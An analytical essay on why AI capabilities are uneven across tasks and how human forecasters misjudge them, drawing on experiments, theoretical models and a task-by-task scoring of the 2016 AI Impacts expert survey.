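The best reply to Narayanan's objection starts from a weaker claim, which Erdil made before Narayanan's essay, that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. The objection doesn't apply to that claim. In the invented example, the correlation across all 1,000 tasks is zero, which already makes human difficulty a poor basis for forecasts.

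Erdil then proposes a rule for predicting which tasks will be hard for AI. The brain should have its biggest advantage in skills that are very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, because natural selection has optimized them most. People also differ little in these skills. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Since we judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best people outperform the rest, we think of chess as hard and muscle control as easy. A forecaster should therefore compare typical and outstanding people who have had equal practice, and expect AI to master the tasks with the widest gaps first. This rule largely avoids the selection problem because it can be applied to tasks that no AI researcher has found interesting.

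In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to predict that AI would automate mathematics, software engineering and digital art relatively early, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons relatively late. That ordering looks right so far, although AI was already improving quickly at mathematics and code when he wrote, and he calls the picture speculative. Object recognition fits the reasoning less well. It is an ancient, useful skill that nearly everyone is good at, yet it was one of deep learning's first big successes. Erdil can answer that AI systems make up for worse learning methods by training on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, but then the amount of data explains much of why some tasks come early.

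### Answers that a computer can check

Toner argues that AI is uneven because tasks differ in four ways: whether anyone can check the answer, whether the task's context fits into the text a model reads, whether somebody is trying to make the system fail, and whether the work is physical. None of these reasons involves evolution.

Checking matters because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. When a program automatically checks whether an answer is right, the resulting training signal is called a verifiable reward. Suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem in two of 100 attempts. A program can easily pick out those two, and the model can learn from them. If the model writes 100 business strategies instead, they may all look plausible, and finding out which would have worked could take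 years.

This would explain why mathematics and code have improved so fast. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy argues that tasks are easier to automate when a computer can easily verify the result. Writing and consulting have no such clear measure of success. He contrasts OpenAI's best paid coding model, which can work for an hour and coherently restructure a codebase, with its free voice mode, which handles silly questions badly. These are different models, as in the olympiad and repair shop examples.

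Toner's example of a task without a good reward signal is planning a summer for two or three children. The parent has to fit together camps of different lengths while considering reviews and where the children's friends are going. The task isn't intellectually demanding, but writing a program to score the result would be difficult. Narayanan makes the same point about law. A computer can play millions of games of chess and learn immediately who won, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, accurate verdict on each.

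However, mathematics and code also consist of text, and code has a huge supply of examples and is worth a lot of money, so models' success in these fields doesn't show how much automatic checking helped. An automatic check means that training could easily improve a skill, but a developer still has to decide to do it. A simple program could draw millions of clocks and mark a model's reading of each one, yet the best model on ClockBench was right only about half the time, perhaps because no company thought clocks were worth the trouble.

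### Skills that leave few traces in data

A model can also fail at something easy because its training data rarely contained it. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved them with a standard algorithm, and wrote each board and its solution as a string of symbols. Bhatia then trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next symbol.

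The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It can't have memorised them, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards and it had seen a million. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it needed to do nothing. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

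This happens because random boards are almost never nearly solved. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. Every solution in the training data passed through a nearly solved board just before the end, but such boards appeared only after a long series of moves, and almost certainly never as a starting position. A person who can solve scrambled boards would find the last move trivial because she understands what the moves are meant to achieve.

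Real language models learn from a far wider range of data, but that data still contains little record of some human abilities, which Mineault and colleagues call "cognitive dark matter". People usually keep doubts about their own work private, a flash of insight happens once, and much social skill is used in conversations that nobody records. The internet has many finished solutions but much less about how people noticed that their earlier attempts were wrong.

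Several leading models of late 2025 were asked to build a small web application for practising chess endgames. They wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most often filled the application with impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn to move and Black was already in check. The program had already imported a chess library that could have caught the error, but the model didn't use it.

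Mineault and colleagues see the same weakness in longer tasks, where small error rates compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. To look for signs of repair, they divide the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, this ratio is about 0.32. A lower ratio means the risk falls as the task goes on. They put the ratio at about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the 50% length rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed.

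That suggests, but does not directly show, that models fail to check their work. A mixture of easy and hopeless tasks would also lower the ratio, even if nobody repaired a mistake. Differences in expertise between people may also explain some of the very low human figure. And even if models do lack these abilities, it is hard to prove that missing data is the reason without adding the data and seeing what happens, as Mineault and colleagues propose.

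### Context and pictures

Some tasks are hard for a model because the information they need isn't written down anywhere. Toner contrasts a codebase, which is text that someone can paste into a model, with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown. The colleague uses several awkward online portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date. She has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or phone them. The work doesn't take exceptional intellect, but even an outsider with a doctorate couldn't do it on the first day.

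Scientific research is too broad a category for a single forecast, because some of its physical work is easier to automate than the rest. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his own equipment, finds that they don't quite work, and tries again. An adviser with decades of practice might diagnose a problem over a video call, but only because of what he has learned from hands-on work. By contrast, some materials science research already suits robots, which can mix powders or liquids and measure the result automatically.

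Toner's point about hostile settings also concerns the circumstances more than the task. A scientist who uses a model to analyse her own data can expect everyone to cooperate. If the same model answers messages from the public, some people will try to trick it. A forecast that AI will be able to "handle correspondence" may be right if all the senders cooperate and wrong if some are hostile.

Models struggle with pictures even when they have all the information they need, as they did in Humanity's First Exam. Toner gives another example from AI Village, a website where AI models use computers to pursue shared goals. A Gemini model that had to sell merchandise online wrote a blog post about the bugs that had held it back, such as a "publish" button that didn't respond. In all but one case there was no bug, and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place without realising it.

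Models seem to have more trouble working out exactly where things are in a picture than naming what it shows. Mineault and colleagues reproduce a ranking of AI abilities that puts visual perception and face recognition in the top tier, but scene understanding and visual reasoning in the middle one. One likely reason is that models learn about pictures partly from captions. A caption may mention a clock on a wall, but it rarely gives the time, and hardly any captions give the number of times two lines cross. If so, poor vision is partly another case of missing data, and training on the right examples could fix some of it quite quickly.

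### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to fit such causes into one theory. They treat training as a limited budget of effort that different abilities compete for. A model learns through many small adjustments, each of which reduces its error on the training objective. The share of adjustment t that goes to ability i is:

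E_i(t) = |⟨∇C_i, g_t⟩| / Σ_j |⟨∇C_j, g_t⟩|

Here g_t is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way. C_i is the model's score on ability i, and ∇C_i is the direction that would raise this score fastest. The angle brackets measure how closely the two directions line up. The shares add up to 1. Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance of the *gains* across abilities over training, whereas Morris and colleagues' index uses a finished model's scores relative to people.

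Some researchers claim to prove that concentrated effort makes gains uneven. They also argue that, with a fixed budget, putting more effort into one ability lowers the guaranteed gains in others, unless improving one also improves the others. Training on algebra, for instance, might well improve physics too.

The first result, that unequal effort produces unequal improvement, is nearly true by definition, because Shu and Wei measure the effort an ability gets by how much each adjustment improves it. The proof also seems to need a stronger assumption than the ones they state. Suppose training has two stages, with one unit of effort in each. In the first, where each unit adds one point, ability A gets 0.1 units and ability B gets 0.9. In the second, where each unit adds two points, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. B has had 1.2 units in total and A only 0.8, but both have gained 1.5 points.

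If the theory is right, uneven effort early in training should predict uneven abilities later, and predict them better than model size does. Making a model bigger without broadening its objective should leave its abilities uneven. The paper is mainly theoretical, so these predictions still need testing on real models.

### An experiment with two layers

Nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps a large model needs for a task, or whether it carries them out. Tsiokos (2026) avoids this problem in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* by using an artificial task in which every step is known.

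The network sees a series of boards. Each board has four weights, placed in any of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, measured in twelfths. A total of 12 or less makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything between is "neutral". A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The mode determines the odds for the next board:

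| Mode | Next board low | Next board neutral | Next board high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network has to output these odds, and it can't work them out from the current board alone. A series that runs high, neutral and one that runs low, neutral may end on identical boards, but the mode is on in the first and off in the second. The network therefore has to read slot 1 correctly and retain information about what came before.

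Tsiokos trained small networks, with about 40,000 adjustable parameters, on the odds alone, without the slot totals. To find out what the networks had learned about the lower layer, Tsiokos used probes, simple classifiers that read a total from a network's internal state. Before training, a probe could read slot 1's total on 26% to 37% of boards. After training, it could read it on 97% to 98%. For the other four slots, which don't affect the odds, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. Their totals had become harder to read but were not completely lost, since a more flexible probe still averaged about 38% on those slots. In a different version of the task where any slot could matter, probes read all five totals on 88% to 95% of boards.

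So the networks mostly learned the part of addition that the objective needed, but even there they had odd gaps. Their average error was more than 30 times smaller than the limit Tsiokos had set for passing. But on series of boards built to test their memory, their worst error in the odds was about 0.25, the whole difference between the two rows of the table. In the worst cases, the networks were as far off as if they had mistaken one mode for the other.

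In a later set of three runs, the networks miscategorized 58, 328 and 87 of all 24,435 distinct boards. About 92% of these miscategorized boards had slot-1 totals in a narrow band around the two cutoffs, which contains fewer than 4% of all boards. A person who can add would find a total of 13 no harder than a total of 18.

Tsiokos examined 162 selected series of boards to see how much of the failure such misreadings explain. The networks failed on 42. In 20 of those (48%), they had also misread the current board. Three failures (7%) were linked to a problem in carrying the mode forward, and 19 (45%) remained unexplained. The series were hand-picked, so these percentages don't describe failures in general. The misreadings also may not have caused the failures they coincided with.

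Other comparisons give better evidence about causes, because Tsiokos changed one thing at a time:

- Some networks had learned to output the slot totals but didn't use that output for their predictions. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards in three runs. When Tsiokos connected the output to the prediction, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39.
- Networks that received the exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. With the same totals as points on a numerical scale, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
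- Tsiokos took a network that added perfectly in all 1,555 test cases and trained it further on prediction alone. After a single adjustment, it was right in only 393, 5 and 518 cases in three runs. Blocking the prediction signal kept all 1,555 correct.

The first two comparisons are evidence that missing data doesn't explain every failure, because the networks in each had the same training data. The networks failed more often when the right information didn't reach the prediction, or reached it in an awkward form. The third comparison looks like the competition between abilities that Shu and Wei describe, but Tsiokos hasn't shown exactly how the damage happens.

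These results come from one artificial task, with three runs per condition and networks much smaller than a commercial model. Tsiokos also developed the theory that inspired the design. I wouldn't use the 48% to estimate anything about ChatGPT. But the experiment shows that a network can have a tiny average error and contain nearly all the information it needs, yet still fail on particular inputs that a person would find no harder than the rest.

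### What a forecaster could have known

A forecaster can answer some of Toner's questions about a task before any AI system can do it, such as whether a program can check the answer, whether the necessary information is written down, and whether the work involves touching things. The forecaster can also find out whether a large collection of examples exists. By 2016, computer chess had shown the value of a clear result, and image recognition had shown the value of examples. Someone who applied those lessons could have expected AI to become capable at mathematics and coding before plumbing and grant administration.

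This is easy to say in hindsight. Toner gave her list in October 2025, after the olympiad golds, so its fit with mathematics is weak evidence. Erdil's list is better evidence because he wrote it in December 2024, before the golds, but he relied on an evolutionary argument as well as data. Earlier forecasters could have used the same evolutionary rule, and it would have misled them about object recognition.

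These clues help predict the order in which abilities arrive, but are much less help with the dates. Mathematical answers were as easy to check in 1990 as in 2025. The change came when researchers got reinforcement learning to work well on language models, and knowing that a proof is checkable wouldn't have told anyone when that would happen. The clues could have stopped a forecaster from being too pessimistic about mathematics *relative to* robotics, but not from expecting both too early or both too late.

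Small, strange failures are even harder to foresee. Someone who had studied the million boards Bhatia used for training could have predicted that his model would struggle with a nearly solved puzzle, but nobody could have guessed it from the 99.9% score. Forecasters outside the big AI companies usually have to predict from scores alone because they don't see the training data.

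## How expectations go wrong in both directions at once

A model that solves mathematical olympiad problems may not be able to read a clock. Forecasters who can't see the model's training data may miss this, because they have to guess how it will do on untested tasks, and the obvious way to guess is to think of it as a person. Nobody checks whether a human olympiad medalist can read a clock, because the medalist can.

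*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this mistake a fallacy of composition. People see a strong performance on a narrow task and infer broad competence, including at untested tasks. The inference is usually sound when it is about people, because many human skills draw on the same underlying capacities. Exams rely on this inference, since a few well-chosen questions can reveal whether a student understands a whole topic. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such a test is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. Otherwise the model can answer those questions correctly without having grasped the concept.

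The same habit can make people expect too little. Someone who can't read a clock is unlikely to win a mathematics olympiad medal, so a person who sees a model misread a clock may assume it is bad at mathematics too.

### Judging a model by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this habit with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong, then gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. But it did worse than people on the problems people found easy, and its success had no detectable relationship with how difficult a problem was for people.

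The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict how ChatGPT would do on particular problems, and another 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. For every ten points of extra human difficulty, predictions fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. So participants knew that human difficulty predicted ChatGPT's performance less well than people's, but they still relied on it, though they should have ignored it.

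Suppose a participant correctly expects ChatGPT to score 82% overall. If her predictions follow the average slope, she expects about 92% on problems that are 30 points easier than average and about 72% on problems that are 30 points harder. ChatGPT actually scores about 82% on both, so her forecast errors are −10 points on the easy problems and +10 on the hard ones. She is surprised in both directions by the same system, even though she is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about AI in general.

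Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem before revising their prediction for another. A failure lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people, and a success raised them more if it was hard. This is a sensible way to judge a pupil. With ChatGPT, however, one mistake on an easy problem can make people too pessimistic about hard problems, and one correct answer to a hard problem can make them too optimistic about easy ones.

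More experience didn't fully correct this. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or an AI, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the researchers had picked the success rates to tempt people into overusing the AI, so the 34% figure is a poor guide to how common the mistake is elsewhere. The difference between the groups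 is better evidence that thinking of the AI as a person causes some of the overuse.

Parents made the opposite mistake in a field experiment with a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expectant parents some of its wrong answers, all equally useless. Some of the mistakes were understandable and others were bizarre. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice about baby food is a bizarre one. The bizarre mistakes lowered parents' expectations by 80% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen bizarre mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

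### How far one answer spreads

School mathematics is too narrow to show how far people generalise. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) used questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, literature and logic. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

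For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They saw no connection, for instance, between a question about a television sitcom and basic arithmetic. So people generalise from one task to others that seem related, not to every task, and they do so more readily after a mistake. In a statistical model trained on the judgements, the average chance of a changed estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

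A language model can succeed at one task and fail at another that people see as closely related. Llama-2 70B, then one of Meta's larger models, correctly tracked a player through a series of swaps in a football team. This made participants more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at a plain sum.

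Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's estimated expectations matched what each model could do. GPT-4 came first for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely than not to be right, but last for a cautious user who wanted 99% confidence. The researchers conclude that more capable models can produce false confidence where the stakes are high. However, the cautious user's scores ran only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model, and they came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order may be partly chance. The overall level of these scores is more informative. It depends almost entirely on questions that a model got wrong, and it implies that people would have given each model slightly better than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

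These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the way people form expectations of AI has probably changed more slowly than the models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants overestimated how closely GPT-4o's choices would resemble human ones, although that experiment was about preferences, not abilities.

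### Easy questions are not a safe zone

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a difficulty level below which people could trust a model completely. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as rearranging a conference timetable. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail at it.

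Nearly all the models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder, so human difficulty was a useful predictor of errors. Dreyfuss and Raux found no such relationship, probably in large part because their questions covered a narrower range. They used only school problems, while Zhou and colleagues included additions with up to 100 digits. Human difficulty can separate very easy questions from very hard ones and still fail to rank the problems in one school test.

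But the easy end of the scale was hardly ever free of errors. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Anyone who had expected OpenAI to fix the simple mistakes first would have overestimated GPT-4 on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

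Participants in a second study by Zhou and colleagues also had trouble judging whether a model's answers were right, and often accepted wrong ones. Relying on their judgment was close to safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because those answers are simple to check. Earlier models had often failed to give any usable answer, which made the failure obvious. Newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, so users who expected too much could miss the errors that should have lowered their expectations.

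Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, so their error rates can't be used to judge current systems. The pattern has survived in a milder form, since even the best models were not right every time on Humanity's First Exam. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of twelve models on a medical assessment task, ran each model three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another, so a person who saw only the flawless run would have expected far too much of them.

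### Guessing between known points

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes the user's problem mathematically. Imagine all tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered points on the line the AI has the correct answer. Everywhere else it has to estimate from the nearest known point on each side. If a gap between known points has length X, and a task lies at distance d from one end, the AI's expected squared error is:

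error = d(X − d) / X

In a gap of length 8, the error is 0.875 one unit from either end and 2 in the middle. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. A user who checks the AI at both ends of the long gap will find it perfect but will be most wrong about the tasks halfway between them.

Averages can mislead the user as well. Suppose gaps of length 2 and length 8 alternate along the line. The average gap is 5, but 80% of randomly chosen tasks fall in a long one, so the gap around a task averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that takes one question from each gap will make the AI look more reliable than users find it. Doubling the number of known points shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4, which reduces the errors, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer gaps.

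Gans assumes that users don't know where the gaps are and learn how reliable the AI is by checking its answers. Each check changes their estimate of the AI's error on that task and on tasks they consider similar. For example, a user's uncertainty about a task might have a variance of 1, the check might add noise with a variance of 0.25, and the user's covariance between this task and another might be 0.5. If the AI's error is then 10 units lower than expected, the user lowers the estimate for the other task by 0.5 ÷ 1.25 × 10, or 4 units. If the covariance is zero, the estimate doesn't change, as with Vafa and colleagues' sitcom and arithmetic questions.

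The user judges the similarities in this calculation and may get them wrong. A user who thinks that anyone good at geometry can read a clock will expect an AI that does well at geometry to read clocks too, and will get a downward surprise if it can't. Upward surprises can come from what Gans calls the abstention trap. Cautious users stop giving the AI tasks that seem unsafe, so if the next version can do them, these users won't find out until they try again, which they may never do.

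Gans's model is theoretical, and he doesn't fit it to data. He places tasks on a line, though real tasks don't lie on one, and assumes that a new version is never worse than the old one at anything. The model adds to the experiments by suggesting why mistaken expectations can last, because people collect most of their evidence about the tasks they already trust AI to do.

### Two groups who used different products

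In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy described a growing gap in how people understand AI. According to the copy of his post on Thread Reader, he thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT some time in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. They laugh at the models' quirks and share videos of the voice mode getting the car-wash question wrong. The Decoder reports that a second group used the newest models of the time, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, in professional tools for programming, mathematics and research. Karpathy said the two groups were talking past each other.

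People in the group that laughed often couldn't tell they were using an old model. Willison (2026) points out that an AI you can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest available, but ChatGPT's voice mode was much weaker than the leading models. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff.

Karpathy was judging from his own social media feed, so his post can't show how large either group was. He also belonged to the professional group himself. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports that he was spending 16 hours a day giving instructions to AI agents. His account is still useful because it separates two kinds of mistake. People who judge AI by an outdated product tend to underestimate the best current systems at almost everything. People who judge it by programming, where progress has been unusually fast, may be right about programming but expect too much elsewhere.

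Both groups had beliefs about what AI could already do, whereas a capability surprise requires a forecast with a date. But a forecast starts from some view of the present, and an error in that view will carry over unless something cancels it. Naming the system or benchmark in advance removes the confusion between products, but not the differences between kinds of work.

### When every surprise has the same sign

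These two kinds of mistake can be written as parts of one forecast error. For each domain, let

e = b + u

where e is the forecast error. The shared part, b, is the forecaster's misjudgement of the overall pace of progress, and it is the same in every domain. The remainder, u, differs between domains. It averages zero, and its standard deviation is s. An outdated impression of all AI systems contributes to b. Expecting AI to find the same things hard as people do contributes to u. The imaginary participant who got ChatGPT's average right had b = 0 and values of u of −10 and +10.

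*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) represents misperception with a single number, the rate at which a person believes performance improves as AI systems get larger. A person overestimates AI if this number is too high and underestimates it if the number is too low. The number is roughly equivalent to b alone, and without u, the model can't represent someone who makes both mistakes at once.

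A surprise is upward when b + u is greater than zero, or in other words when u is greater than −b. If u follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), the share of domains with upward surprises is:

P(e > 0) = P(u > −b) = P(u/s > −b/s) = Φ(b/s)

Dividing u by s gives a variable that follows the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(x) is the proportion of that curve below x. Because the curve is symmetrical, the same proportion lies above −x, which gives the last step. If the domains are also independent, the chance that all ten domains in a list have upward surprises is Φ(b/s) raised to the tenth power.

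| b/s | Share of surprises that are upward | Chance that all ten are upward | Chance that ten domains include both directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 84% | 18% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 79% | 21% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

If forecasters underestimate AI by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between domains, they will still overestimate it in about one domain in six, and a list of ten domains will have an 82% chance of including at least one overestimate. The chance that AI exceeds forecasts in all ten domains reaches 50% when the average error is about 1.5 times the standard deviation, and 95% when it is about 2.6 times. If forecasters overestimate AI on average, the same figures apply with the directions reversed.

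So surprises in both directions will usually appear together unless the shared error is large compared with the spread. According to the table, a shared error equal to the spread (b = s) would produce about eight upward surprises for every two downward ones, so a few downward surprises are no evidence that forecasters judged the overall pace correctly.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real errors may be lopsided, which the bell curve doesn't allow for. For example, a predicted score of 95% can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. Cantelli's inequality, which doesn't assume any particular shape, limits the share of downward surprises to at most s² / (s² + b²) when b is positive. That limit is 50% at b = s, 20% at b = 2s and 10% at b = 3s. The bell curve gives 16%, 2% and 0.1%, so it could greatly overstate how consistently surprises run in one direction.

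Assuming independence probably errs in the other direction. Mathematics and coding both benefit from answers that a computer can check, so a forecaster who underestimates progress in one will probably underestimate it in the other. If u has a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of domains, the chance of ten upward surprises at b = s rises from 18% to about 46%. With perfect correlation it is 84%, because the ten domains are then equivalent to one. With only one set of forecasts, we also cannot distinguish a shift in u that affects every domain from a larger b.

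The shared error may also vary in size across domains. Suppose a forecaster expects all progress to happen a year later than it does. The forecast could be 80 points too low on a benchmark where scores rise by 80 points in a year, but only 2 points too low on one where they rise by 2. On the slower benchmark, a small negative u is enough to turn an upward surprise into a downward one. Such domains will produce more downward surprises than a single average value of b would suggest.

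Finally, the formula assumes the domains are a fair sample, but people rarely choose them that way. If forecasters expect AI to struggle wherever people do, their errors will tend to be positive on tasks that are hard for people and negative on easy ones. A list of olympiads and doctoral exams will then produce a higher b than a list of clocks and errands, even for the same forecaster and AI systems. The ratio of b to s for any real list has to come from scored forecasts, such as those AI researchers made in 2016.

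## The 2016 expert survey, scored task by task

In May and June 2016, a team led by the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. The team contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading conferences the year before, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The 32 tasks are more useful for studying surprises than the survey's best-known question, which asked when machines will outperform people at everything, because many of the dates forecast for the tasks have passed.

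AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of the questions. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person considered four tasks picked at random, so the forecast for any one task comes from only 24 to 52 people.

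### Nine expected, ten done

In early 2023, Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), using the answers of experts who had given numbers of years. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, but he subtracted a year because a lab might need that long to carry out a feasible task. He then compared what the experts had expected within five and a half years with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the 32 tasks, and he judged that ten had been done.

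Levermore also found that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics, although the forecast as a whole looks excellent. The calculation below uses his published table to show how large these errors were. It groups the tasks roughly by kind and estimates the chance the experts gave of success within five and a half years by drawing straight lines between their 10%, 50% and 90% dates.

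| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected | Judged done | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 | −2.3 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Answering questions, explaining, essays and coding | 6 | 1.6 | 5 | +3.4 |
| Everything else | 16 | 3.4 | 4 | +0.6 |
| All tasks | 32 | 9.2 | 10 | +0.8 |

The total came out right largely because the experts overestimated AI's progress in games and underestimated it in language and code. In the notation of the previous section, the shared error b was close to zero, but the domain-specific errors u were large.

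The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the tasks independent, there would still have been a 37% chance of none of the three robot tasks being done, so the robotics lag was weak evidence in 2023. The chance of one success or fewer in games would have been about 4%, and the chance of five or more in language and coding less than 1%. The last figure makes the experts' forecasts look worse than they were, though, because those tasks weren't independent. One kind of system, the large language model, accomplished most of them within about two years.

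### Would a uniform correction have helped?

Levermore also gave the experts a Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. For each task, take the probability that the experts gave, subtract 1 if the task was done or 0 if it wasn't, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all N tasks:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random gets 0.33 on average.

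To keep things simple, Levermore rounded every forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Poker was at 90% and AI had done it, so it added only (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum. StarCraft was at 50% and AI had not done it, which added 0.25. Writing simple Python programs was at 10% and AI had done it, which added 0.81.

The first version of his analysis gave the experts a score of 0.19. He then changed beating the best StarCraft players from done to not done, and explaining moves in a computer game from not done to done. The number of tasks done stayed at ten, but the score worsened to 0.21. So two forecasts with the same total can differ in how well they predict which tasks get done.

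He then tested whether the experts would have done better by being more cautious or more optimistic about everything. The second column shows the results from the first version, and the third shows the results from Levermore's corrected version.

| Every forecast moved | First version | Corrected version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Not moved | 0.19 | 0.21 |
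| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Applying the same correction to all the experts' predicted dates did not improve their score, whether it moved the dates earlier or later. One of those shifts should have helped if the experts had mostly underestimated AI or mostly overestimated it.

The rounding is somewhat unfair to the "sooner" forecasts. The experts gave Python programming a 50% chance within ten years. Dividing that time by 1.5 gives 6.7 years, which is closer to the truth, but the forecast still rounds down to 10%, so its score doesn't improve. With the straight-line probabilities used for the table of task groups, the original forecasts score 0.22, compared with 0.23 when every time is multiplied by 1.5 and 0.25 when every time is divided by 1.5. The original forecasts still score best, but by a smaller margin.

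This test alone can't show that some of the experts' dates were too early and others too late, because shifting a perfect forecaster's dates would also make the forecasts worse. But the experts did make errors, and six tasks account for about 70% of their total penalty under Levermore's rounding rule: writing Python code, transcribing speech, creating video of a scene from a new angle, explaining game moves, and answering two kinds of difficult question. AI did all six sooner than the experts thought likely. A correction large enough to fix those forecasts would have made the ones for StarCraft and laundry much worse.

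### Did the experts know what would come first?

In his last test, Levermore shuffled the forecasts so that each task got the dates the experts had given for another task. The score worsened to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would progress fastest.

It is only slight evidence, because he shuffled the forecasts once and got an unusually bad result. Under his rounding rule, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about 11% of shuffles do at least as well as the experts' real forecasts. Ten of the 32 tasks, or 31%, were done. Someone who knew that total in advance and gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The experts didn't know the total, but the matching score shows how little their ranking of the tasks contributed.

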